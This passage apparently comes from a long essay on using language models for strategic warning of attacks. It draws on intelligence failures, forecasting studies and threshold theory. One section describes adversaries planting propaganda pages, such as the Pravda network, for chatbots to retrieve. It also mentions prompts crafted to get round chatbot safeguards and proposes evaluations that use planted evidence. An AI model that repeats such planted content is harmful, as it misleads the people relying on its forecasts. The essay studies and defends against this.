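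Evidence from terrorism also counts against the conclusion. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 plots and attacks against American targets that failed between 1987 and October 2010. Most of the foiled plots failed because police or intelligence services obtained very precise information about a particular group, often from ordinary police work, and few failed because an analyst had linked faint clues. Dahl acknowledges that he studied no successful attacks, so he can't say whether the authorities had equally precise information before some of those. His findings may also apply less to foreign governments, because a police informant can get much closer to a terrorist cell than to a foreign cabinet.

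### The query decides what the model sees

A language model could read all 1,000 reports in the example above, so reading time limits it much less than it limited the analysts of 1941. But it can read only what its searches return. On the web, the noise includes reprinted wire stories, rumour and commentary, and its volume depends mostly on how much attention a crisis is getting. Once a crisis is in the headlines, hundreds of columns discuss whether war is coming, but few contain a fact that was not public the day before.

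A query that repeats the forecasting question, such as "Will A attack B?", makes this worse because the columns use the same words. A notice that a provincial hospital has postponed operations to free beds for soldiers may contain neither "attack" nor the name of country B, so the model has to search specifically for news about hospitals to find it.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a paper on how additional news can make forecasts worse, uses a routine that tries to search beyond the wording of the question. The model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes a set number of short queries from them. A second prompt is then used to rate each article's relevance to the original question from 1 to 6. This rating does not measure how far an article should move the forecast. A column speculating about an invasion is highly relevant to a question about an invasion, and so are ten more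 columns that repeat it, even though the repeats add little evidence.

Rumours are harder to handle than copies, since some are true. In January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported a rumour that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if relations broke down. Naval intelligence told Kimmel that it gave the story no credence. That was reasonable, since the story was second-hand and unsupported, but a filter that deletes all unconfirmed reports would have deleted this one. It would be better to keep such a report, label it as a rumour and look for evidence to confirm it.

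Intelligence agencies make a similar choice when they decide what to collect, a step known as tasking. In *Constructing Cassandra*, Jones studied four events that surprised the CIA: the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that the agency's culture distorted tasking all four times, and that later stages reinforced the initial error. He quotes a saying from the trade, "You rarely find what you're not looking for". A model that searches repeatedly could reinforce its early errors in the same way, as it bases each round of queries on the results of the last.

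*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model called EF-8B on questions that ask for a particular answer, such as a name. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when it did not. Part of the gap probably arises because the press is more likely to mention outcomes that are easy to foresee. Even so, a model that chooses among the candidates in what it reads would have done badly with the warning of 27 November 1941, which did not list Hawaii.

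### Does added news improve forecasts?

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested whether news helps models forecast. They collected about 10,000 questions that had appeared on the forecasting sites Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold between January and July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. Many were useless, such as a daily coin flip, and 392 remained after filtering. They drew 150 of these, 25 in each of six subject areas.

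GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered every question twice. The first time, they saw only the question and its posting date. The second time, they also saw up to ten news excerpts that a search engine had returned for the text of the question. Karkar and Chopra removed excerpts published after the posting date, some of which the search engine's date filter had missed. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers. The four-model averages are calculated from the published results.

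| Subject | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| All | 64% | 62% | 63% | 66% |

News made almost no difference overall because gains in finance and sports offset losses in entertainment and technology. GPT-5 was the only model that improved in total, from 94 correct answers out of 150 to 99. The other three each answered three to six fewer questions correctly. GPT-5 was the newest of the four, so stronger models may be better at using news, though a gain of five questions could easily be luck.

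In geopolitics, the subject closest to strategic warning, GPT-5 stayed at 21 correct answers out of 25 when given news, while GPT-4.1 fell from 22 to 19. The high scores without news suggest that the right answer was usually "no" and that the models usually gave it. Such a test reveals little about whether they would notice the rare case where the answer is "yes".

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these seem to contain an error. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the 22 correct answers would have contributed at most 0.25 each and the three wrong ones at most 1 each, for an average no higher than 0.34. The scoring probably treated some models' confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes", a problem that doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

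The researchers describe three ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one. One is *rumour overweighting*, in which the model treats talk of an event as if the event were under way. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model without news answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from late April and May that such a rise was "likely", it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65. The question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline. A model used to monitor a border could make the same mistake after reading headlines that an invasion is likely.

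*Recency bias* means giving the latest reports too much weight against the longer record. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would stand above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, the model answered no, on the grounds that the index had little time to break through 6,000. It switched to yes after reading about record highs. This is weak evidence of bias, because the model's new confidence was only 0.54, and a forecaster can reasonably be wrong when the odds are nearly even. In warning, the same bias could make a model lower its estimate of the threat during the lull that Grabo described, after the last visible preparations.

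In *definition drift*, the news changes how the model interprets the question. A model was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Its search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and it answered about the trucking show instead. Military exercises that recur under one name could cause the same confusion, since a search may return last year's reports.

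Karkar and Chopra illustrate each error with one case, so it is unclear how common the errors are. Their models also could not search for themselves and received only the news retrieved using the question's wording. A model able to search could have noticed the trucking show in the results and tried a better query. The experiment therefore tests giving a model a fixed set of news, which is a weaker procedure than letting it investigate.

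Results are better when the model does its own searching. Besides the modest gain already described, *AIA Forecaster* reports a second comparison in which search lowered the Brier score by 27%, from 0.116 to 0.085. It also reports tests with prediction-market prices, which summarize what traders believe. Prices alone lowered the score to 0.103, about 42% of the improvement from search. Prices and search together lowered it to 0.075, so search added something that prices did not. But some of the value of search on ordinary forecasting questions may come from finding what other people already expect, which would be little help before an attack that nobody expects.

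How a model processes news after retrieval also affects its forecasts. *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026) forecast numerical series, including market data, from past values and news. The forecasts got worse when the news was removed. They also got worse when the model shortened the articles without a component trained to judge how much to cut, which the paper attributes to added noise and lost signals. A summary of a long report on a military exercise could easily omit the only sentence about field hospitals.

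### What no search can find

Some evidence is not on the web. Jones distinguishes secrets from mysteries, as writers on intelligence often do. A secret is a fact that an opponent is hiding, such as the Soviet plan to put missiles in Cuba. A mystery has no answer yet because the outcome still depends on what people will do, so no spy could have found out the date of the Iranian revolution in advance.

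A decision to attack can be a mystery until it is made and a secret afterwards. The Japanese carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November 1941, but the leadership in Tokyo did not give its final approval for war until 1 December. Before that approval, even a perfectly placed source could have reported only a plan. Afterwards, very few people knew the target. Tokyo had not told its own ambassador in Washington, so the Americans could not have learned the target by reading his telegrams.

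A model that reads public sources has less access to the decision than those codebreakers had. It can find the effects of a decision that involve many people, such as cancelled leave, chartered ships or the departure of diplomats' families. If the forces are already in place and only a few leaders know the date, the public record may look the same in the week before an attack as in an uneventful week. In that case, the best possible forecast from open sources is a raised probability that stays level until the attack. An evaluator who expects it to climb towards 100% is asking for information that the model had no way to get.

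### Measuring what retrieval adds

An evaluation should therefore run the same model on the same questions without search, with search, and with a curated file in place of search. People who know the region but not the outcome should compile the file from documents that were public on the forecast date. They should include evidence for and against an attack, and prepare files for quiet periods too. A file compiled with hindsight would contain Wohlstetter's signals without the noise, and almost any model given that file would appear to foresee the attack.

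The difference between the first two conditions measures what retrieval adds, and the difference between the second and third measures what it missed. If the Brier scores were 0.12 without search, 0.11 with search and 0.07 with the file, search would have achieved only a fifth of the available improvement, and better queries would be the obvious priority. If even the file brought no improvement, either the public record held no useful evidence or the model could not use it. Giving the same file to experienced human forecasters would help to distinguish the two. Evaluators should also report how often search made a forecast worse, because large gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

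## Preconceptions and deception

An analyst who finds the right report still has to decide what it means. A preconception is a belief about the adversary that governs how she interprets new evidence, and deception is evidence that the adversary produces to confirm such a belief. She needs prior beliefs to apply Bayes' rule, because they set the odds before the new evidence. They become a problem when they also set the likelihood ratios, so that every new sign looks normal and the odds never change.

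Deception can make an indicator worthless without hiding it. In the earlier example, a call-up of reservists had a likelihood ratio of 4. If the adversary starts calling up reservists in 80% of ordinary quarters, the same rate as before an attack, the ratio falls to 1 and a call-up is no longer evidence of a coming attack. The adversary can also produce reassuring signs, such as public interest in a truce. A government that plans to attack has at least as much reason to produce these signs as one that does not, so they should barely lower the estimated probability of an attack. An analyst who never considers deception will take them as evidence of peace.

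### Egypt and Israel, October 1973

In 1973 Egypt wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This belief, which became known as "the Conception", was reasonable when the analysts formed it. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, was spying for Israel, and his documents supported it.

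In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for war with the weapons they already had. They planned to cross the Suez Canal and stop where their own anti-aircraft missiles could still protect them, so they no longer needed long-range bombers to deal with the Israeli air force. Israeli intelligence continued to assume that Egypt would not go to war without the bombers.

Egypt disguised its mobilisation as a large exercise, which began on 1 October 1973. It had already called up and released reservists about twenty times that year, and on 4 October it sent some of the latest call-up home, as an army would when an exercise was ending. Syria was also massing troops, which Israeli analysts attributed to fear of an Israeli strike, since Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September.

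Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on. On 4 October the families of Soviet advisers began leaving Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which an exercise could not easily explain. The next day military intelligence listed signs of an offensive along the canal but still rated war as unlikely, because it saw no change in Egypt's view of the balance of forces. Marwan's warning that war would start on 6 October arrived only hours before the attack.

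The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry into the war, put much of the blame on the analysts' continued belief in the Conception. But the belief had held up recently, when the attack that some Israelis expected in May 1973 did not come.

### Hamas and Israel, October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, sent thousands of attackers into Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israel had known since 2018 of the plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to a military review panel, reports that intelligence officers obtained a much more detailed version in May 2022. Most of the senior officers who discussed it thought Hamas was using the plan to build up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had several dozen attackers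 crossing at six to eight points.

The Israeli military published its own inquiry in February 2025. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes an English summary, which says the military had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Israeli officers thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting. Hamas encouraged this view. It publicly sought a ceasefire while it prepared to attack, according to Zitun's report on the inquiry, *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. In the month before the attack, it also revived protests at the border fence, which gave its men cover to plant explosives there.

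The day before the attack was unusually calm. A duty intelligence officer told investigators that he had found nothing to write in his daily report, which is the weakness of current reporting that Grabo described. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that signs then appeared, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units, and that officers found a plausible explanation for each. They pointed out that similar things had happened before, and they thought Hamas was nervous because a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate the group's leaders.

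Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) summarises the Shin Bet's own findings, which Israel's domestic security agency published in March 2025. At 1:00 a.m. the agency reported emergency preparations by Hamas but judged that Hamas did not want to escalate. Two hours later it told the other security bodies that the SIM cards, together with other signs, could point to an offensive. The small team it sent south could do little against an attack of that size.

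A few people had read the plan correctly. A non-commissioned officer known as "V" studied Hamas's training and warned her superiors in an email that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", according to IDA, a US defence research institute. In the weeks before the attack, the military also set up "red teams" to argue against the prevailing view, but according to Ynet they largely agreed with it when they reported at the end of September.

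A committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the military's investigations and reported in November 2025. According to Israel National News, it concluded that Israel had not lacked intelligence, and that a professional analysis of what the military already held could have led to an alert. Retired general Roni Numa, who leads the panel on Jericho Wall, reached a similar view in 2026. *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (Israel National News, 2026) reports him as saying that the military had failed to realise that it did not understand Hamas.

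These accounts come from institutions examining their own conduct, and the military panels had no mandate to examine political leaders. The Shin Bet partly blamed the government's policy of buying calm in Gaza, while the prime minister's office blamed the head of the Shin Bet for not waking the prime minister that night. No state commission with wider powers exists yet. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that a bill to create one passed a preliminary vote by 65 to 50 on 25 November 2026.

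### Did the two failures have the same cause?

The military's inquiry put 7 October in the same class as Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. The similarities to 1973 are close. Both times, Israel saw the adversary's preparations and explained some of them as fear of Israel. The adversary had made its preparations look routine, and warnings from junior officers changed nothing.

But the two beliefs differed in kind. The Conception set a definite condition for war, so analysts could have checked it by asking whether Sadat still cared about the bombers. The belief about Hamas was a judgement of its character, and analysts could make much of what Hamas did fit it, reading protests as bargaining and quiet as a sign of deterrence. In 1973 Israel also had a fairly accurate picture of Egypt's forces and misjudged mainly Egypt's intentions. In 2023 it misjudged both Hamas's forces and its intentions, and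 the Shin Bet overestimated the strength of the border barrier. Israel had a spy close to the Egyptian leadership in 1973, but it had few sources in Gaza in 2023, after Hamas exposed an Israeli operation there in 2018.

"Preconception" therefore describes both failures but doesn't fully explain either. Their shared error was that nobody had decided in advance what evidence would be enough to give up the belief. In JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7*, a military official says there had been no deep discussion of "What if we are wrong?"

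Suppose that on the night of 6 October an analyst had put the probability of an attack at 1% and thought each of five signs twice as likely before an attack as at other times. Five independent signs would raise the probability to about 24%, but if fear of assassination had caused all five, they would count as one sign and raise it only to 2%. The officers' explanation was therefore reasonable to consider, but the estimate depended heavily on whether it was true, and the military's inquiry found that nobody made a structured assessment that night.

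Comparing the signs with past behaviour did not settle what they meant either. The Shin Bet discounted the SIM cards because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. That was the right comparison, but The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2025) reports that Herzi Halevi, then the head of the military, said the earlier activations had been on a smaller scale. Israel also learned during the war that Hamas had come close to launching the attack at least twice, in spring 2022 and spring 2023. Some earlier signs that seemed harmless may have been real preparations for an attack that Hamas postponed.

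### The status quo in a model's instructions

A language model can acquire something like a preconception from its instructions. Metaculus gave the same prompt to 65 of its own bots in a forecasting tournament in early 2026. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no", and one that leads to "yes". It also includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", since the world usually changes slowly.

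This is good advice for most questions, because news reports concentrate on things that might change, and a model that has just read twenty of them may easily overrate the chance of change. But it can make forecasts worse in the few cases that matter for warning.

Suppose a model follows 100 border disputes. In 95 of them little is happening, and no attack comes. In the other five an army is preparing seriously, and two attacks follow. Without the instruction, the model forecasts 15% for the quiet disputes and 50% for the dangerous ones. With it, the forecasts fall to 5% and 20%.

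| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, 95 quiet disputes | 15% | 5% |
| Forecast, 5 dangerous disputes | 50% | 20% |
| Brier score, all 100 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| Brier score, 5 dangerous disputes | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The instruction halves the overall Brier score, so a tournament would reward it. But in the dangerous disputes, the forecast falls to 20%, when the true rate is 40%, and the score gets worse. A reader who only looks at disputes with forecasts above 25% would now miss all the dangerous ones.

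These numbers are invented, and nobody can tell from the tournament whether the line has this effect, because Metaculus used the same prompt for every model it compared. The request for a "yes" scenario may offset any such effect a little by making the model consider how an attack could happen.

The line has two further problems. A base rate already reflects how slowly the world changes, so a model that starts from the base rate and then adds weight to the status quo counts the same fact twice. The status quo is also unclear when an army has been massing for a month, because it could mean continued peace or a continued build-up. For warning, it would probably be better to ask the model how often similar preparations were followed by an attack.

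### The language of the question

A model's answers about a conflict also depend on the language of the question. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this on the war in Ukraine with GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chupilkin wrote a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian statement on each of ten topics. One of the pro-Russian statements was that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war. Each model rated its agreement with all twenty statements ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 ratings in total.

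The score for a language is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with negative scores throughout, but the lean was much stronger in Ukrainian (−70) than in Russian (−45). Swedish scored −54 and Mandarin −43. Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, was closest to zero at −27.

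Chupilkin then matched countries to their official languages and compared the scores with political data. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia had generally given Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors). Their people also tended to have better opinions of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries). He suggests that propaganda in each language may have entered the models' training text, but he did not trace any propaganda in that text.

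Weak comprehension and uneven translation may explain part of the pattern. A model that understands a language poorly may give answers nearer the middle of the scale, and since all the scores were negative, this would look like a shift towards Russia. Software produced and checked the translations, so some statements may also be stronger in one language than in another. Weak comprehension could account for the Sango results, but it is unlikely to explain those in Russian or Mandarin, because the models were trained on a great deal of text in both languages.

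The statements were also mostly about blame and justice, and the study did not ask for forecasts. A model could blame Russia less when asked in Russian and still give the same probability of an offensive next month, so the 25-point gap does not show that warning estimates would differ by 25 points. The gap is still a reason to check whether they differ by language, especially for a model that searches the web, because the language of its queries also determines which country's press it reads. A Russian query about troops near Ukraine in January 2022 would have returned many official statements that the troops were there for exercises.

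### Planted content

An adversary can also write pages for models to find. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers removed the network's sites from their training data, but this doesn't protect a model that finds the sites through search.

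Researchers disagree about how often this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots had repeated the claims 33% of the time (described in Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, found a far lower rate. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland, asking each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site cast doubt on the claim, though about a third of them presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

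The study also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones meant to get round the chatbots' safeguards, and for including in its rate some answers that identified the claim as disinformation. The study's own test was small and entirely in English. Both rates depend so heavily on the choice of prompts that neither is a good estimate of how often ordinary users see such claims.

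In a third test, ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, ran 300 queries in five languages and found that 18% of the answers cited content attributed to the Russian state. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views. These figures are not comparable with NewsGuard's 33%, because an answer can cite a source without accepting its claims.

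The main disagreement is over why chatbots cite Pravda sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that the cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The study concludes that ordinary users will rarely come across this material, which seems right.

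This is much less reassuring for warning. Few reliable outlets cover the obscure local events, such as the closure of a railway line, that may be the first signs of an attack. A model that investigates them will ask the kind of narrow question that led chatbots to Pravda sites. An adversary could easily fill the gap with a few articles blaming the closure on track repairs. All three tests dealt with propaganda, so they don't show that any state has tried to hide an attack from a model this way. They also used chatbots from 2025, and newer models may be better at judging sources.

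Real negotiations can mislead just as false articles can, as the conflicting diplomatic signals before the strikes on Iran in February 2026 illustrate. A filter for unreliable websites would not remove an accurate report of talks.

### Is a machine freer of preconceptions?

One argument for using models in warning is that they have no career to protect and no country to be loyal to. This argument has some merit. The military's inquiry found that Israel's intelligence directorate preferred harmony to debate, and a model does not risk a promotion by disagreeing with a general. It could also make a fresh estimate each day, without having defended the previous one in front of colleagues.

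The beliefs in 1973 and 2023 came mainly from evidence rather than from career or loyalty. The Conception in 1973 came from good documents that had gone out of date, and the belief in 2023 that Hamas was deterred came from years in which it seemed to behave as expected. A model learns from published text, much of which repeats what experts believed at the time. Many outside observers also thought in September 2023 that Hamas was deterred, so a model trained on their work would probably have started from the same belief.

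Asking several models only partly solves the problem. The three models in Chupilkin's test came from competing companies but ranked countries in a similar order, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analysts. Telling a model to argue the opposite case may also work no better than the red teams of September 2023 if the model draws on the same sources.

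Numa was shocked to learn that some intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and understood the culture. His criticism does not apply directly to current language models, which can do much more than transcribe, but it shows how an organisation can lose the people who would notice a machine's mistakes.

Models do have preconceptions, but these are much easier to identify than a person's. In an afternoon, evaluators can ask a model the same question a hundred times, in ten languages, changing one report each time, without the model remembering its earlier answers. Nobody could have tested the head of Israeli military intelligence this way.

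Evaluators should ask each forecasting question in several languages and framings. One version might ask whether A will attack B by 31 March, and another whether that date will pass without an attack. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Other versions could call the same troops a "build-up" or an "exercise", or leave out the instruction about the status quo. In each language, the model should answer once after its own search and once from a fixed set of documents whose translations have been checked by human translators. If its answers differ between languages only after its own search, the search results are the likely cause. If they also differ with the fixed documents, the cause is more likely to be the model itself.

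The test should also include cases with planted misleading evidence, in a closed archive so that the false articles don't reach the public web. Evaluators could add a false report that an exercise is ending and the troops are going home, first from one site and then from five that copy it, and measure how far the model's estimate falls. Other cases should include planted false alarms, and some should include reassuring reports that are true, because otherwise a model that discounts all reassuring reports would pass the test.

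## When to issue a warning: rarity, thresholds and costs

Even a system that interprets its indicators well and resists planted evidence produces only a probability, so someone has to choose how high that probability must be before a warning is issued. The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm missed attacks and false alarms do.

### Discrimination and willingness to warn

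Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse such choices. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. It assigns every period one of four outcomes. A period with an attack is a *hit* if a warning came first and a *miss* if none did. A period without an attack is a *false alarm* if there was a warning and a *correct silence* if there wasn't. These categories don't cover the partial successes that Ikani describes.

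The hit rate is the share of attacks that a warning preceded. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which the system warned. Both rates depend on discrimination, which is how well the system's probabilities separate the periods before attacks from the rest. They also depend on the threshold for warning, which reflects only how willing someone is to issue one.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the difference with breast-cancer screening. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the probability of cancer is above 5% might catch 80% of cancers but also alarm 20% of healthy women. If she lowered the threshold to 2%, she might catch 95% of cancers and alarm 50% of healthy women, without being any better at reading X-rays.

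Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the system never warns and both rates are zero, and ends at the top right, where it always warns and both are 100%. If the system has no discrimination, the curve follows the diagonal between these corners, and better discrimination lifts it above the diagonal. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen pre-attack period a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet one.

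A test of two older language models shows how a single score can mix the two up. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o predicted whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise above 130% of their recent level within 30 days. Seven of the 22 countries had received little English-language coverage relative to their level of violence. Those seven supplied 210 test cases, of which 53 were escalations. The paper compared the language models with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used eleven measures of recent violence and no country names. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published results. F1 is a common score that combines the hit rate with the share of warnings that were right.

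| Little-covered countries | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, country and dates only | 100% | 100% | 0.403 |
| Llama, with past event counts | 40% | 31% | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 60% | 72% | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o, with past event counts | 15% | 22% | 0.167 |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 53% | 0.400 |

Llama, given only the country and the dates, predicted escalation every time. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in four heavily covered countries, so it missed all five cases there, including Israel in October 2023. These results are at the two corners of the curve, where predictions do not distinguish cases that escalate from cases that don't. The paper concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting, but a model given only a name and a date has almost no information to tell one month from another.

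The two rates suggest that adding event counts helped Llama slightly in these countries. It went from no discrimination to a little, nearly as much as the statistical model had. The paper reports that the counts made Llama worse, judging by its drop in F1, but F1 fell because Llama warned less often. GPT-4o did worse than chance with and without the counts. Neither model could search, so the test is weak evidence about current search-enabled systems, but it is a good reason to distrust F1.

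### A year of watching fifty pairs of states

Suppose a system monitors 50 pairs of hostile states and decides every week, for each pair, whether to warn of an attack. In a year it makes 2,600 decisions. Three attacks occur, and it warns of two. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 2%, it also raises about 52 false alarms across the 2,597 decisions where no attack occurred.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
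|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | 52 | 54 |
| Silence | 1 | 2,545 | 2,546 |
| Total | 3 | 2,597 | 2,600 |

An attack followed only two of the 54 warnings. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no attack followed, is therefore 96%. The false-alarm rate is 2% because it divides the same 52 false alarms by the number of quiet pair-weeks rather than the number of warnings.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The system is about 33 times as likely to warn before an attack as in a quiet week (67% divided by 2%), which makes its warning stronger evidence than most single indicators. But the odds of an attack start at 3 to 2,597, so multiplying them by 33 raises them only to about 100 to 2,597, a probability of 3.7%.

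For half the warnings to be right, the system could raise only two false alarms in the year. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall 26-fold, from 2% to 0.077%, or about one quiet pair-week in 1,300. Catching more attacks would help much less. If the system had caught all three and still raised 52 false alarms, 5.5% of its warnings would have been right.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The system made the right decision in 2,547 of the 2,600 pair-weeks, or 98.0%, but a system that never warned would have scored 99.9%.

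Rarity also makes it risky to generalize from tests in which the event is common. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) evaluates how well language models predict whether deaths will exceed 130% of their baseline in the next two weeks, using 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Deaths exceeded that level in 65 cases, or 21%. A system with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the one above would catch about 43 of these escalations and raise about five false alarms. It would be right in 90% of its warnings, compared with 3.7% for the system above, even though its discrimination would be no better.

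The choice of cases can also make the false-alarm rate look better. If the operators added 50 pairs of friendly neighbours, such as Norway and Sweden, and the system warned about none of them, its false-alarm rate would halve to 1%, but its users would still receive the same 54 warnings.

### What a warning has to be worth

A warning that is right 3.7% of the time may still be worth acting on. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would avert if the attack came, and *p* the probability of the attack. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* whether or not the attack comes. Someone who doesn't take it loses *L* with probability *p*, an expected loss of *pL*. Acting is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

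*p* > *C*/*L*.

*L* covers only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If a warning comes too late for most of the precaution to work, *L* shrinks and the threshold rises.

Roulston and Smith (2004) applied this rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers leave work for an hour and lose $10 each. A wolf that eats three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%. Even if he follows this rule perfectly, up to nine in ten of his alarms may be false, and the villagers may stop coming.

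In the 50-pair example, a user who acts on every warning takes 54 precautions and averts two losses. This is worthwhile if the loss is more than 27 times the cost of a precaution. If the loss is more than 2,546 times the cost, the user should take the precaution even without a warning, because one attack occurred in the 2,546 pair-weeks that had none. The warnings are useful to any user whose ratio of loss to cost is between these limits, which is a wide range given that 96% of the warnings are wrong.

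*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* warns against waiting for certainty, which in effect sets the threshold near 100%. Such a threshold would make sense only if the precaution cost almost as much as the loss it averts.

The threshold can also be stated as the strength of evidence it requires. Swets and colleagues give a general formula for the best point on the ROC curve. With the costs used here and a base rate *b*, it says to warn when the likelihood ratio of all the evidence together exceeds

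(1 − *b*)/*b* × *C*/(*L* − *C*).

The first factor is the odds against an attack, about 866 to 1 in the example. If the loss is ten times the cost, the evidence must be about 96 times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the loss is 500 times the cost, the evidence needs to be only 1.7 times as likely.

### Two users and one forecast

Suppose the system's forecast probability of an attack next week is 4%. An airline could reroute its flights around the area for $1 million and avoid a loss of $500 million, so its threshold for acting is 0.2%. A neighbouring government could call up its reservists for $200 million and avoid a loss of $2 billion, so its threshold is 10%. The airline should reroute its flights, but the government should not yet call up its reservists.

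No single warning threshold would suit both the airline and the government. If the system warned only above 10%, it would issue no warning at 4%, and the airline would accept an expected loss of $20 million to save $1 million. If it warned at 0.2%, a government that acted on the warning would spend $200 million to avert an expected loss of $4 million. Whoever sets the threshold for a yes-or-no warning therefore makes an assumption about the users' costs, as Roulston and Smith point out, usually without telling the users. If the system reports the probability of 4% instead, each user can apply its own threshold.

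Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, draw the same distinction between analysts, who estimate probabilities, and policymakers, who make the value judgement about when to sound an alarm. This division seems right for a language model too. A developer who trains a model to be cautious about predicting war, or to err on the side of alarm, has made part of that judgement for every user.

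But people do not always use probabilities well. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half of them and 75 for the rest. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, some a recommendation, some both and some neither. Recommendations were better at keeping players to the action that was best on average, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Players who saw both got most of the benefit of each.

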